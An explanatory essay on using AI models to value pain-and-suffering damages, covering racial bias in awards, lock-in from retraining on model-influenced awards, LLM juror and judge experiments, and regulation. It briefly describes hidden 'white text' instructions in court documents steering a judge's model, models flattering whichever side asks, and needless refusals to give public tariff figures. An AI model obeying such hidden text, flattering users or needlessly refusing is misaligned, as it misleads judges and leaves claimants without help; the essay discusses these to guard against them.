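### Errors that juries share

The juries' errors in the example cancel out because some awards are too high and others too low, which would not happen if most juries undervalued the same people's pain.

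There is evidence that American jurors value the same injury differently depending on the victim's race. Gilboa and Kricheli-Katz (2025), in *Biased Evaluation of Pain and Suffering Damages*, varied the victim's race and gender in an experiment on head and knee injuries. Participants thought that White victims suffered more than Black victims from the same head injury. For both injuries, they awarded Black men significantly less for pain and suffering than anyone else, but did not penalize Black women compared with White women and men. Cardi, Hans and Parks (2020), in *Do Black Injuries Matter?*, also reported lower awards to Black plaintiffs than to White plaintiffs with the same injuries, though they describe their results as complex.

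Gilboa (2022), in *The Color of Pain*, argues that bias enters these awards twice. Doctors and nurses often underestimate how badly Black patients are hurt, partly because of old myths that Black people have tougher bodies and feel less pain. Their notes then reach the jury as apparently objective evidence, and the jurors may have the same bias. If medical records made an injury look 20% less severe and jurors took off another 10%, an award that should be $100,000 would be

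100,000 × 0.8 × 0.9 = $72,000.

Gilboa adds that such a gap weakens deterrence, since carelessness towards Black people costs less than carelessness towards White people.

A model that did not use race would suggest $80,000, removing the jurors' part of this gap but keeping the part that comes from the medical records. Colossus had the same weakness because it scored injuries from diagnoses and treatment. Any formula that multiplies medical bills has it too.

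The usual test for bias would miss this. If a researcher changed only the word "Black" to "White" in a case file, the medical notes would stay the same, and the model could give $80,000 both times. To find the problem, researchers would have to compare the notes with something independent of them, such as the patients' own reports of their pain.

Gilboa proposes "Equalizing Ratio Tables" that would show how far awards to Black and White plaintiffs differ. A court could then multiply the jury's award to close the gap. If Black plaintiffs received 80% as much for the same injuries, the multiplier would be 1 / 0.8 = 1.25.

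The later experiment suggests that one ratio for each race would be too crude. Suppose Black men receive 70% of the right award, Black women receive 100%, and the two groups are the same size. The average is 85%, so the multiplier is about 1.18. If the right award is $100,000, a man's award would rise from $70,000 to about $82,000, which is still too low, and a woman's would rise from $100,000 to about $118,000, which is too high. The tables would need separate ratios for men and women, and perhaps for different injuries. A court that openly adjusted awards by race would probably also face legal challenges.

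### How an old value survives retraining

A model that learns from awards can preserve a value after most people have given it up. Suppose people now think that severe depression caused by an accident deserves $100,000, but a model trained on older awards suggests $50,000. Judges look at the model's figure and give it a weight w between 0 and 1:

award = (1 − w) × current view + w × model's figure.

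The developer then retrains the model on the new awards, and the process repeats. Each round multiplies the gap between the model's figure and people's current view by w, so

gap after t rounds = wᵗ × initial gap.

With a weight of 0.8, the first awards are 0.2 × $100,000 + 0.8 × $50,000 = $60,000. The retrained model's figure is then $60,000, the next version's is $68,000, and after five rounds the figure is about $83,600, which leaves about 33% of the original gap. If the model were retrained every three years, as often as the French government planned to revise its official reference, five rounds would take 15 years.

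Awards would look much more consistent from the start. If judges' own views of the same case have a standard deviation of $40,000, and they put a weight of 0.8 on a shared figure, the standard deviation of their awards falls to $8,000. Anyone who evaluated the system by its consistency would call it a success, although the first awards would be $40,000 below what judges on average thought right.

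| Weight on the model's figure | Gap left after 5 rounds | Gap left after 10 rounds | Standard deviation of awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | $40,000 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.1% | $20,000 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 11% | $8,000 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | $2,000 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | $0 |

At a weight of 1, the model learns only from its own figures and the gap never closes. This is complete lock-in, in which a value judgement persists because later decisions build on earlier ones that contained it.

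Hardt (2026) studied the general version of this loop in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. The same loop arises when a video site predicts what people will watch and then promotes those videos. Hardt proved that, with suitable safeguards, retraining moves towards whatever part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model, even if that part is small. Here that part is the 20% of each award that comes from the judge's own view. This is reassuring about the eventual figures, but less so for claimants who are underpaid in the meantime.

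People's views may also keep changing. If the current view rises by $5,000 between each version of the model and the next, a weight of 0.8 eventually leaves the model's figure $25,000 behind, and the gap remains as long as views keep rising at that rate.

Hardt's work also suggests a way to measure how much influence a model has. In the example, three versions in a row suggest $50,000, $60,000 and $68,000. The second increase is 0.8 times the first, so the weight is 0.8. The current view must then be

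(60,000 − 0.8 × 50,000) / (1 − 0.8) = $100,000.

A regulator could use this to correct the figure at once instead of waiting 15 years. It works only if judges' views and the weight stay the same between versions, and random variation in real awards would make the estimate rough.

#### When trust in the model grows

The weight judges give the model might increase over time. A judge who sees that the model agrees with dozens of recent awards may trust it more, without realizing that those awards followed the model. If the weight started at 0.8 and moved halfway to 1 after every round, about 65% of the original gap would never close.

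*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar process for beliefs in general. A model learns what its users believe, and the users take its answers as independent confirmation, so both sides count the same evidence twice. In the paper's mathematical version, 100 users and one AI system settle permanently on a false belief if they all give each other's stated confidence more than a tenth of the weight they give their own.

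Qiu and colleagues also looked at records of real conversations with GPT models. The variety of ideas in users' messages dropped suddenly after new versions came out and stayed lower, although in some cases it increased over time. That fits their hypothesis, but the new versions might also have attracted different users or tasks. The data don't show that anyone changed their view of what an injury is worth.

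A court system could weaken the feedback loop by having judges decide one case in twenty, chosen at random, without seeing the model's figure. If the developer trained the next version only on those awards, that version would catch up with current views in one round of training, however much weight judges gave the model in other cases. This would work poorly for rare injuries, since the sample might not include any. Judges would also remember the model's figures from their other cases, which could influence the awards they made without it.

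### Models in the place of jurors and judges

In several experiments, language models decided the same cases as human jurors or judges. Most concerned guilt or points of law, not the size of awards, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The experiments still give some idea of how a model can be more consistent than people yet share their biases.

Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Jurors*, gave GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the transcript of a mock sexual assault trial. They collected 2,304 responses and compared them with people's responses from an earlier experiment. The models' ratings of the probability of guilt, on a scale from 0 to 100, had standard deviations of 2.7 to 11.8. People's ratings had standard deviations of 22 to 32, depending on the version of the trial.

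Like the human jurors, the models were also harsher on White defendants than on Black ones, although Claude showed no significant difference. They gave higher probabilities of guilt when the alleged victim had reported the assault sooner, a pattern that was hardly visible in people. Replacing people with these models would have reduced the noise, but it would have kept one bias and added what may be another.

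Later models may be less prone to such effects. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) found in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* that the order of the evidence affected GPT-4o's judgements and, less strongly, GPT-5.2's. Changing the prompt did not reliably remove the effect.

#### Following the law, including a cap on pain

Other experiments suggest that models are less likely than judges to depart from the law. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had already decided. The study varied the precedent and the defendant's character. The judges tended to favor the more sympathetic defendant, though the law gave them no reason to. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, much as law students had done.

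*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) then used newer models and a case much closer to an ordinary injury claim. A passenger had been severely injured in a car crash, and a court had set her nonpecuniary damages at $750,000. The judge had to choose between Kansas law, which capped such damages at $250,000 when the original experiment took place, and Nebraska law, which had no cap. The right choice depended on where the crash happened, where the parties lived and which state's court heard the case.

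The 61 federal judges in the original experiment followed the law 52% of the time, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed it every time. The judges seemed reluctant to apply the cap, choosing Kansas law in 31% of cases though it was correct in 46%. Some less capable models showed a similar pattern.

Posner and Saran doubt that all of the judges' departures were errors. One of the two legal tests requires the court to find the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which leaves room for judgement. The judges also had only 50 minutes. But if some of them avoided the cap because they thought it unfair, the experiment is directly relevant to lock-in, because a model that always applied the cap would put no pressure on the law to change.

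Kansas's highest court struck down the state's cap on nonpecuniary damages in 2019, and the supreme courts of 14 states have struck down such caps. The public could read and criticize those decisions. That is a better way to change a value than having individual judges choose the wrong state's law, which helps only the claimants who happen to get those judges. Values could therefore still change if models followed the law reliably, as long as people kept the power to change the law.

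The experiment doesn't show what sum either model would have chosen, since the court had already set it.

#### When models have to name a sum

There is less evidence on sums of money, and it is weaker. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, asked five models how much an employer should pay for discriminating against its workers. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers ranged from $20 million to $325 million, and ChatGPT 5 Thinking's from $8 million to $35 million. On average, each of the five models awarded about 1.6 to 3 times as much when the company was prestigious.

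Liu used only ten answers for each version of one invented case, which did not concern pain. Some of the difference could be reasonable if the answers reflected an assumption that prestigious companies pay higher wages. Still, the wide range suggests that the consistency Sun and colleagues found for guilt may not extend to amounts of money, where the scale is as open-ended for models as it is for jurors.

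Taking the median of many answers from one model would remove most of this scatter, but it would not remove an error the answers share, such as giving too much weight to an employer's prestige.

Asking a model to play many different jurors may not restore the variety of a real jury. In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell found that GPT-4, Claude and Gemini repeatedly failed to reproduce how real jurors interpreted evidence in mock trials. The errors were not random, so averaging more simulated jurors would not remove them. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) did find that simulated jurors with different profiles reached different verdicts in criminal cases, but their decisions often followed ideology or affinity with the defendant, which are not the differences a court would most want to preserve.

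### Juries and tariffs fix values too

Models should be compared fairly with existing systems, which can also entrench values. The English guidelines summarize awards by judges who consulted earlier editions, so they have the same feedback loop as a model that learns from awards. Ireland's government declined to raise its 2021 amounts. And if most American juries undervalue Black men's pain, replacing one jury with another does little to help.

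One advantage of juries is that they can respond to changes in public attitudes without waiting for anyone to revise a table or retrain a model. If the public comes to take depression more seriously, the next jury can award more for it. But two juries in the same week may award very different sums for similar suffering.

When every decision of a certain type relies on the same algorithm, researchers call this "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming of a single crop. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) warns that courts and other institutions that share one model could miss new legal trends and unusual circumstances. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) think critics exaggerate the danger, though they write mainly about hiring.

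Critics fear that if all employers use the same hiring algorithm, it will shut some people out of work entirely. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs stays the same, so when the algorithm rejects one applicant, another gets the job. This reply doesn't apply to injury awards, which have no fixed total. A shared model can undervalue every claim at once, leaving the difference with defendants and their insurers.

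Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a single algorithm loses the benefit of combining independent judgements. They point out that one can combine several algorithms into one, though they are unsure how practical this is. For injuries, a court could take the median figure from several developers' models. If five models were off by −$20,000, −$10,000, $0, $10,000 and $20,000, the median would be exactly right. But if all five had been trained on the same awards, and those awards were too low, the models might all be about $20,000 too low, and so would the median.

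They also argue that a shared algorithm can make discrimination easier to find, and this applies to awards. A researcher can give a model a thousand versions of the same broken wrist, changing the claimant's age, job or race, and see whether the figure changes, which nobody can do with a jury. Such tests have limits, as the example of biased medical notes shows, but researchers would learn much more from them than from a single verdict.

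A developer could also correct a model faster than a parliament can usually amend a tariff. If tests showed that a model undervalued depression, the next version could fix this for all its users. But the same power would let a company change what millions of people believe an injury is worth without a vote, and perhaps without noticing that it had done so.

Developers could reduce that risk by publishing each new version's figures for a few hundred standard injuries alongside the previous version's. Claimants' groups and insurers could then object to changes, as they do when a minister revises a tariff. If courts relied on the figures, a public body would also need the power to set them, because a developer has no particular authority to decide what a child's death or a lost hand is worth.

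## How a model should answer a request for a figure

Governments may take years to decide who should control shared figures, but people are already asking language models what an injury is worth. A model can reply in six ways:

1. decline to give a figure
2. explain how courts value the harm, without an amount
3. report a scheduled amount from a tariff or guideline
4. predict a range of likely awards and give its sources
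5. rank the harm against others
6. state its own valuation.

The third reply is usually best where an official amount exists. Otherwise, the fourth is usually best, provided the model has real awards to base it on.

### What each reply is good for

A model that declines to give a figure avoids misleading a claimant with one that is too high. GPT-5.4 almost never predicted that the European Court of Human Rights would award nothing. A claimant who trusted an overestimate might turn down a fair offer, which in England can mean paying extra legal costs.

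But refusing can also harm people, mostly those without lawyers. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) tells judges that a chatbot may be the only advice some litigants get. Suppose an insurer offers £2,500 to a driver who had whiplash for 16 months after a crash in June 2025. The tariff amount is £3,445. If a model won't discuss amounts, the driver could lose £945, while the insurer can still use its software and records of past settlements.

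Explaining only the valuation method helps someone judge any offer without anchoring them to a number. It suits rare injuries with few comparable awards. It is a poor reply when the amount is in a public table, because the model could look it up in seconds and someone who is in pain or grieving may not manage to find it alone.

A scheduled amount is the easiest kind of figure to check, though the model still has to get the date, the country and the person's entitlement right. The Judiciary of England and Wales warns that chatbots often rely heavily on American and historic law, so a claimant in Leeds might be told about jury verdicts that no English judge would follow. People may also take a scheduled amount as a judgement of how much their suffering matters, and the model should tell them it is not.

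If there is no tariff, a claimant deciding whether to accept an offer needs a predicted range for what a court would award. Such predictions are often inaccurate and repeat any unfairness in past awards, but the claimant has to deal with the courts as they are. In a claim for depression, the model can give the predicted range and add that the public seems to take depression more seriously than many compensation schemes do.

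People and models can both rank harms fairly well. A judge could ask whether a proposed award for a scar is out of proportion to awards for a lost finger. But a ranking doesn't produce an amount until somebody sets the scale. It would also be grotesque to rank a child's death against other harms in a reply to the child's parent.

The best argument for a model stating its own valuation is honesty. Its choices imply prices whether or not it states them, and people can't challenge a price they never see. Someone may also want a frank opinion, as they might from a friend. However, a popular model's opinion could reach millions of people, and the model may not have a stable opinion to report. In the test of an hour's wait, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices implied a price of about €11 in English and €30 in Dutch.

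When someone asks a model for its opinion, it can give reasons without inventing a sum, for example that an offer looks low because the pain is permanent and the claimant can no longer play the violin. If researchers ask for a valuation to test the model, it should give one, since such tests are the main way to find out what values it has.

### Four people who might ask

| Who asks | What they have to decide | Most useful reply | What to avoid |
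|---|---|---|---|
| Bereaved parent | Whether to claim, and what to expect | The fixed sum, if there is one, and who receives it | Putting a price on the child |
| Claimant without a lawyer | Whether to accept an offer | A tariff amount or predicted range, and the facts that would change it | A single figure that ignores the chance of getting nothing |
| Insurer's adjuster | What to offer | The same range the claimant would get | The least this person might accept |
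| Judge drafting a decision | What to award | The guideline range and comparable decisions | A finished award to sign |

A claimant without a lawyer may leave out the most important fact, such as their share of the blame for the accident. Suppose the guideline range for a broken wrist is £12,000 to £20,000 and the insurer offers £9,000. If the claimant was 25% to blame, the bottom of the range falls to £9,000, so the model should ask about blame before it calls the offer unfair. It should also ask whether the wrist is still stiff and what the claimant can no longer do, because those facts could move the award up the range.

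A claimant and an insurance adjuster who describe the same wrist injury should get the same range. Developers could test this by submitting one file twice, once as the claimant and once as the insurer, and comparing the figures. A consistent gap would mean the model was favoring one side, probably by telling people what they wanted to hear.

The adjuster might instead ask for the lowest sum this claimant would accept. An insurer could argue that bargaining is legal and that claimants' lawyers use AI to get the highest sum they can. That justifies helping both sides make their best honest arguments, but not lowering an offer because the claimant is behind on the rent, which has nothing to do with the injury.

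A judge's award binds the parties. Later judges and models may also learn from it, so a mistake can spread. The model should therefore find comparable decisions and leave the amount to the judge. The judge needs to open each decision, because AI tools sometimes invent cases.

The parties' documents can also carry hidden instructions. The Judiciary of England and Wales warns about "white text", which a computer can read but a person can't see. A claimant could hide "£80,000" in a witness statement this way, and the judge's model might suggest a higher figure as a result.

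### A sample answer for a bereaved parent

Suppose a mother in England writes that a careless driver killed her 15-year-old son in March 2026, and asks how much she can claim for her grief. A model that can look up current law might answer:

> I'm so sorry about your son. If the driver was legally at fault, the law in England and Wales sets a fixed bereavement sum of £15,120 for deaths since 1 May 2020, under section 1A of the *Fatal Accidents Act 1976*. I checked this on 5 December 2026. If you and his father were married, you share the sum, normally £7,560 each. If you weren't, it all goes to you. The figure doesn't measure what you have lost or what his life was worth. Every family that qualifies gets the same amount, and you won't have to prove how much you loved him. You may be able to claim funeral costs separately, and there may be another claim if you saw the crash and became ill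 because of it. His brothers, sisters and grandparents can't claim the bereavement sum. There is usually a three-year time limit, so it's worth talking to a solicitor who handles fatal accidents, though it doesn't have to be today. If the insurer has sent you an offer, I can go through it with you.

Saying that the sum doesn't measure the loss is accurate as well as kind. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2020) reported that the Ministry of Justice saw the award as a "token payment". The amount also depends on where in the United Kingdom the claim arises, which has no bearing on how much a parent grieves. *English law and the value of life*, a page by the law firm Barcan+Kirby, gives a fixed sum of £19,700 for Northern Ireland. According to the same page, Scotland has no fixed sum, and damages there reached £140,000 in one case.

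The sample answer omits these comparisons because they would probably hurt her, but the model should give them if she asks why the sum is so low. If she had asked what her son's life was worth, instead of what she could claim, the model should first have said that no sum could express that. It could then have offered to explain what compensation the law allows.

If the user hasn't given the son's age, the model should ask for it before mentioning any amount, because parents can't claim this sum for an adult child.

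### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

#### Ranges instead of single figures

The Strasbourg benchmark gives a good reason to prefer ranges. Pu and colleagues report that half of the best system's predictions were within €2,315 of the award, but that its 95th-percentile error was €37,819. Suppose the system predicts €4,000, and the spread of its errors is about the same whatever amount it predicts. A range of roughly €1,700 to €6,300 would contain the award about half the time. To contain it 95% of the time, the range would have to run from zero to almost €42,000.

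A range means little without an estimate of how often awards fall inside it. The ranges that Colossus gave adjusters usually had the same percentage width, so they couldn't reflect how uncertain each claim was. If a model estimates that its ranges contain 80% of awards, someone can check whether about 80 of the awards in 100 finished cases fell inside them.

The range should also be wider for unusual cases. The best system's average error was €8,143 in cases that resembled the ones it had learned from, and €20,987 in cases that a legal expert had expected to be difficult, such as those with both several applicants and several violations.

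#### Writing down a figure first

Recording their own figure first, as suggested earlier, would suit judges and adjusters who use a model, but the anchoring experiments didn't test whether this works for injury awards. People might stick to their first number to seem consistent, or change it as soon as they see the model's.

Either way, the record shows how much weight the person gave the model:

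weight = (final figure − first figure) / (model's figure − first figure).

If a judge first writes £30,000, sees £20,000 from the model and awards £22,000, the judge has moved £8,000 of the £10,000 towards the model's figure, a weight of 0.8. In the feedback model described earlier, a weight that high would leave a third of an old error in place after five rounds of retraining. A court that recorded judges' first figures could notice the problem within months.

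Asking people to name a figure first is a safeguard that doesn't suit everyone. A claimant who has never seen an injury award has little to base a figure on, and if they type a guess, it may anchor the model. It would be cruel to ask a bereaved mother to do this.

#### Showing comparable awards

This safeguard has the best experimental support, from Bavli and Mozer's trials with mock jurors. Because a list of poorly matched cases can still skew awards, a model should explain how it chose the cases and include any in which the claimant got nothing.

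Showing similar past cases to the person is probably better than relying on the model to use them well, since such cases made GPT-5.4's predictions worse.

#### Naming the value choices

The example of the injured knee shows why a model should state the price it used for a year of full health, but there is little evidence about how people use this information. A caveat after a single figure may not cancel the figure's influence. Giving two figures, such as the £18,000 and £60,000 for the knee, each with the price per year used to calculate it, would at least avoid presenting one as the answer.

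#### Logging

Records let outsiders check whether figures have drifted. State regulators could criticize Allstate's inconsistent tuning of Colossus because they could demand the company's documents and claims data. A useful log for a language model would contain the model's version, the kind of figure it gave, its sources, and the eventual offer or award.

Real claims are a slow way to detect drift, because the injuries themselves differ so much. The set of standard injuries suggested earlier works faster. If n answers come from each version of a model, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

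standard deviation × √(2 / n).

Suppose a model's answers about one invented wrist injury have a standard deviation of £5,000. With 100 answers from each version, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is about £700, so a change of £2,000 would be easy to see. If figures for real claims have a standard deviation of £40,000, the same precision would require 6,400 claims for each version.

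Fixed tests can't show whether people follow the figures, so a court or insurer would also need logs of real claims. These logs contain medical details. The dispute over DataJust showed that whoever keeps them should store as little as possible and delete it on a set date.

### What the rules cover

The European Union's AI Act classes some AI systems as "high-risk", including those that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. The duties for high-risk systems include keeping logs and allowing human oversight. The National Law Review reports that an amendment delayed the duties for this group from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

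The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain where the limits lie. Applied to injury figures, they give roughly these results:

| Tool | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Drafts an award for a judge | Yes |
| Analyzes the facts of a judge's case and suggests relevant past decisions | Yes |
| Searches past decisions by keyword | No |
| Helps an expert whom the court has appointed to report on the injury | Possibly |
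| Helps an arbitrator whose decision is binding | Yes |
| Helps a mediator whose proposal nobody has to accept | No |
| Helps a claimant or the claimant's lawyer | No |

Insurers' claims software also appears to fall outside the category. The insurance uses that the Act lists as high-risk are risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Essential Services* says that these do not include software for working out how much to pay on a health insurance claim.

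The strictest duties apply to tools for judges, who already give reasons and whose decisions the parties can often appeal. Those duties don't apply to the software behind many settlement offers, or to the chatbot that a claimant consults about an offer. This has some logic, because a judge's order is compulsory and an offer isn't. But a person who needs money quickly may have little choice but to accept the offer.

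Under 2025 changes to European rules on settling consumer disputes out of court, people must be told if automated tools play a part in the decision, and they can ask for a human to review the outcome. Insurers could give injured people the same two rights when software helps to set an offer.

#### Guidance for English judges

England is outside the EU and relies on guidance from its senior judges. Under the October 2025 version, judges may use AI for summaries and administrative work, but the guidance doesn't recommend it for legal analysis or for legal research they can't verify independently. Judges are personally responsible for everything produced in their name. They don't generally have to disclose the preparatory work behind a judgment, so a claimant might never learn that a model had suggested an amount.

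The guidance also tells judges never to enter private information into a public chatbot, which would rule out pasting in a claimant's medical report and asking for a figure. If a litigant seems to have used a chatbot, the judge can ask what checks they made. That would be a good time to ask where a claimed sum came from.

#### Developers' own rules

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to give balanced information on contested questions and generally not to volunteer opinions on divisive ones. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, asks for an objective point of view by default. Both support leaving a model's own valuation out of an ordinary answer. Neither is a good reason to withhold a tariff amount, which is on the public record, and Anthropic's document also says that refusing needlessly has downsides.

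### Courts that already use such tools

The Council of Europe keeps a public list of AI and other digital tools in justice systems. The February 2026 version, which the Greek Ministry of Justice reproduces in *ΕΦΑΡΜΟΓΕΣ ΤΝ ΣΤΑ ΔΙΚΑΣΤΙΚΑ ΣΥΣΤΗΜΑΤΑ* (2026), has 243 entries, some repeated. Only four are in the category for predicting lawsuit outcomes.

One of those four comes close to an official source of injury figures. A court in Genoa and the Sant'Anna school in Pisa have worked since 2019 on a system that identifies patterns in past decisions, so that judges can check their own decisions against those patterns. They have applied it to nonpecuniary damages and to harm from stress and bullying at work. The entry is too short to show whether judges see typical amounts or how accurate the results are.

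British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal is an online tribunal for people without lawyers. It handles car accident injury claims worth up to 50,000 Canadian dollars. A tribunal like this would be a natural place to offer ranges of past awards, since it could publish them to both sides at once.

Australia has gone further with software that suggests how to divide property after a separation. Split-Up, a program from 1995, suggests to family court judges what percentage each person should get. Amica, a government-supported website launched in 2020, makes suggestions directly to couples, based on factors such as the length of the relationship, each person's contributions and their future needs.

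Dividing property is easier than valuing pain, because the shares have to add up to 100% and both people can see what there is to divide. A program that suggests 60% when the right share is 50% has made a limited error. Pain has no total to divide, so a court that wanted an equivalent of Amica for injuries would first have to set a scale of amounts.
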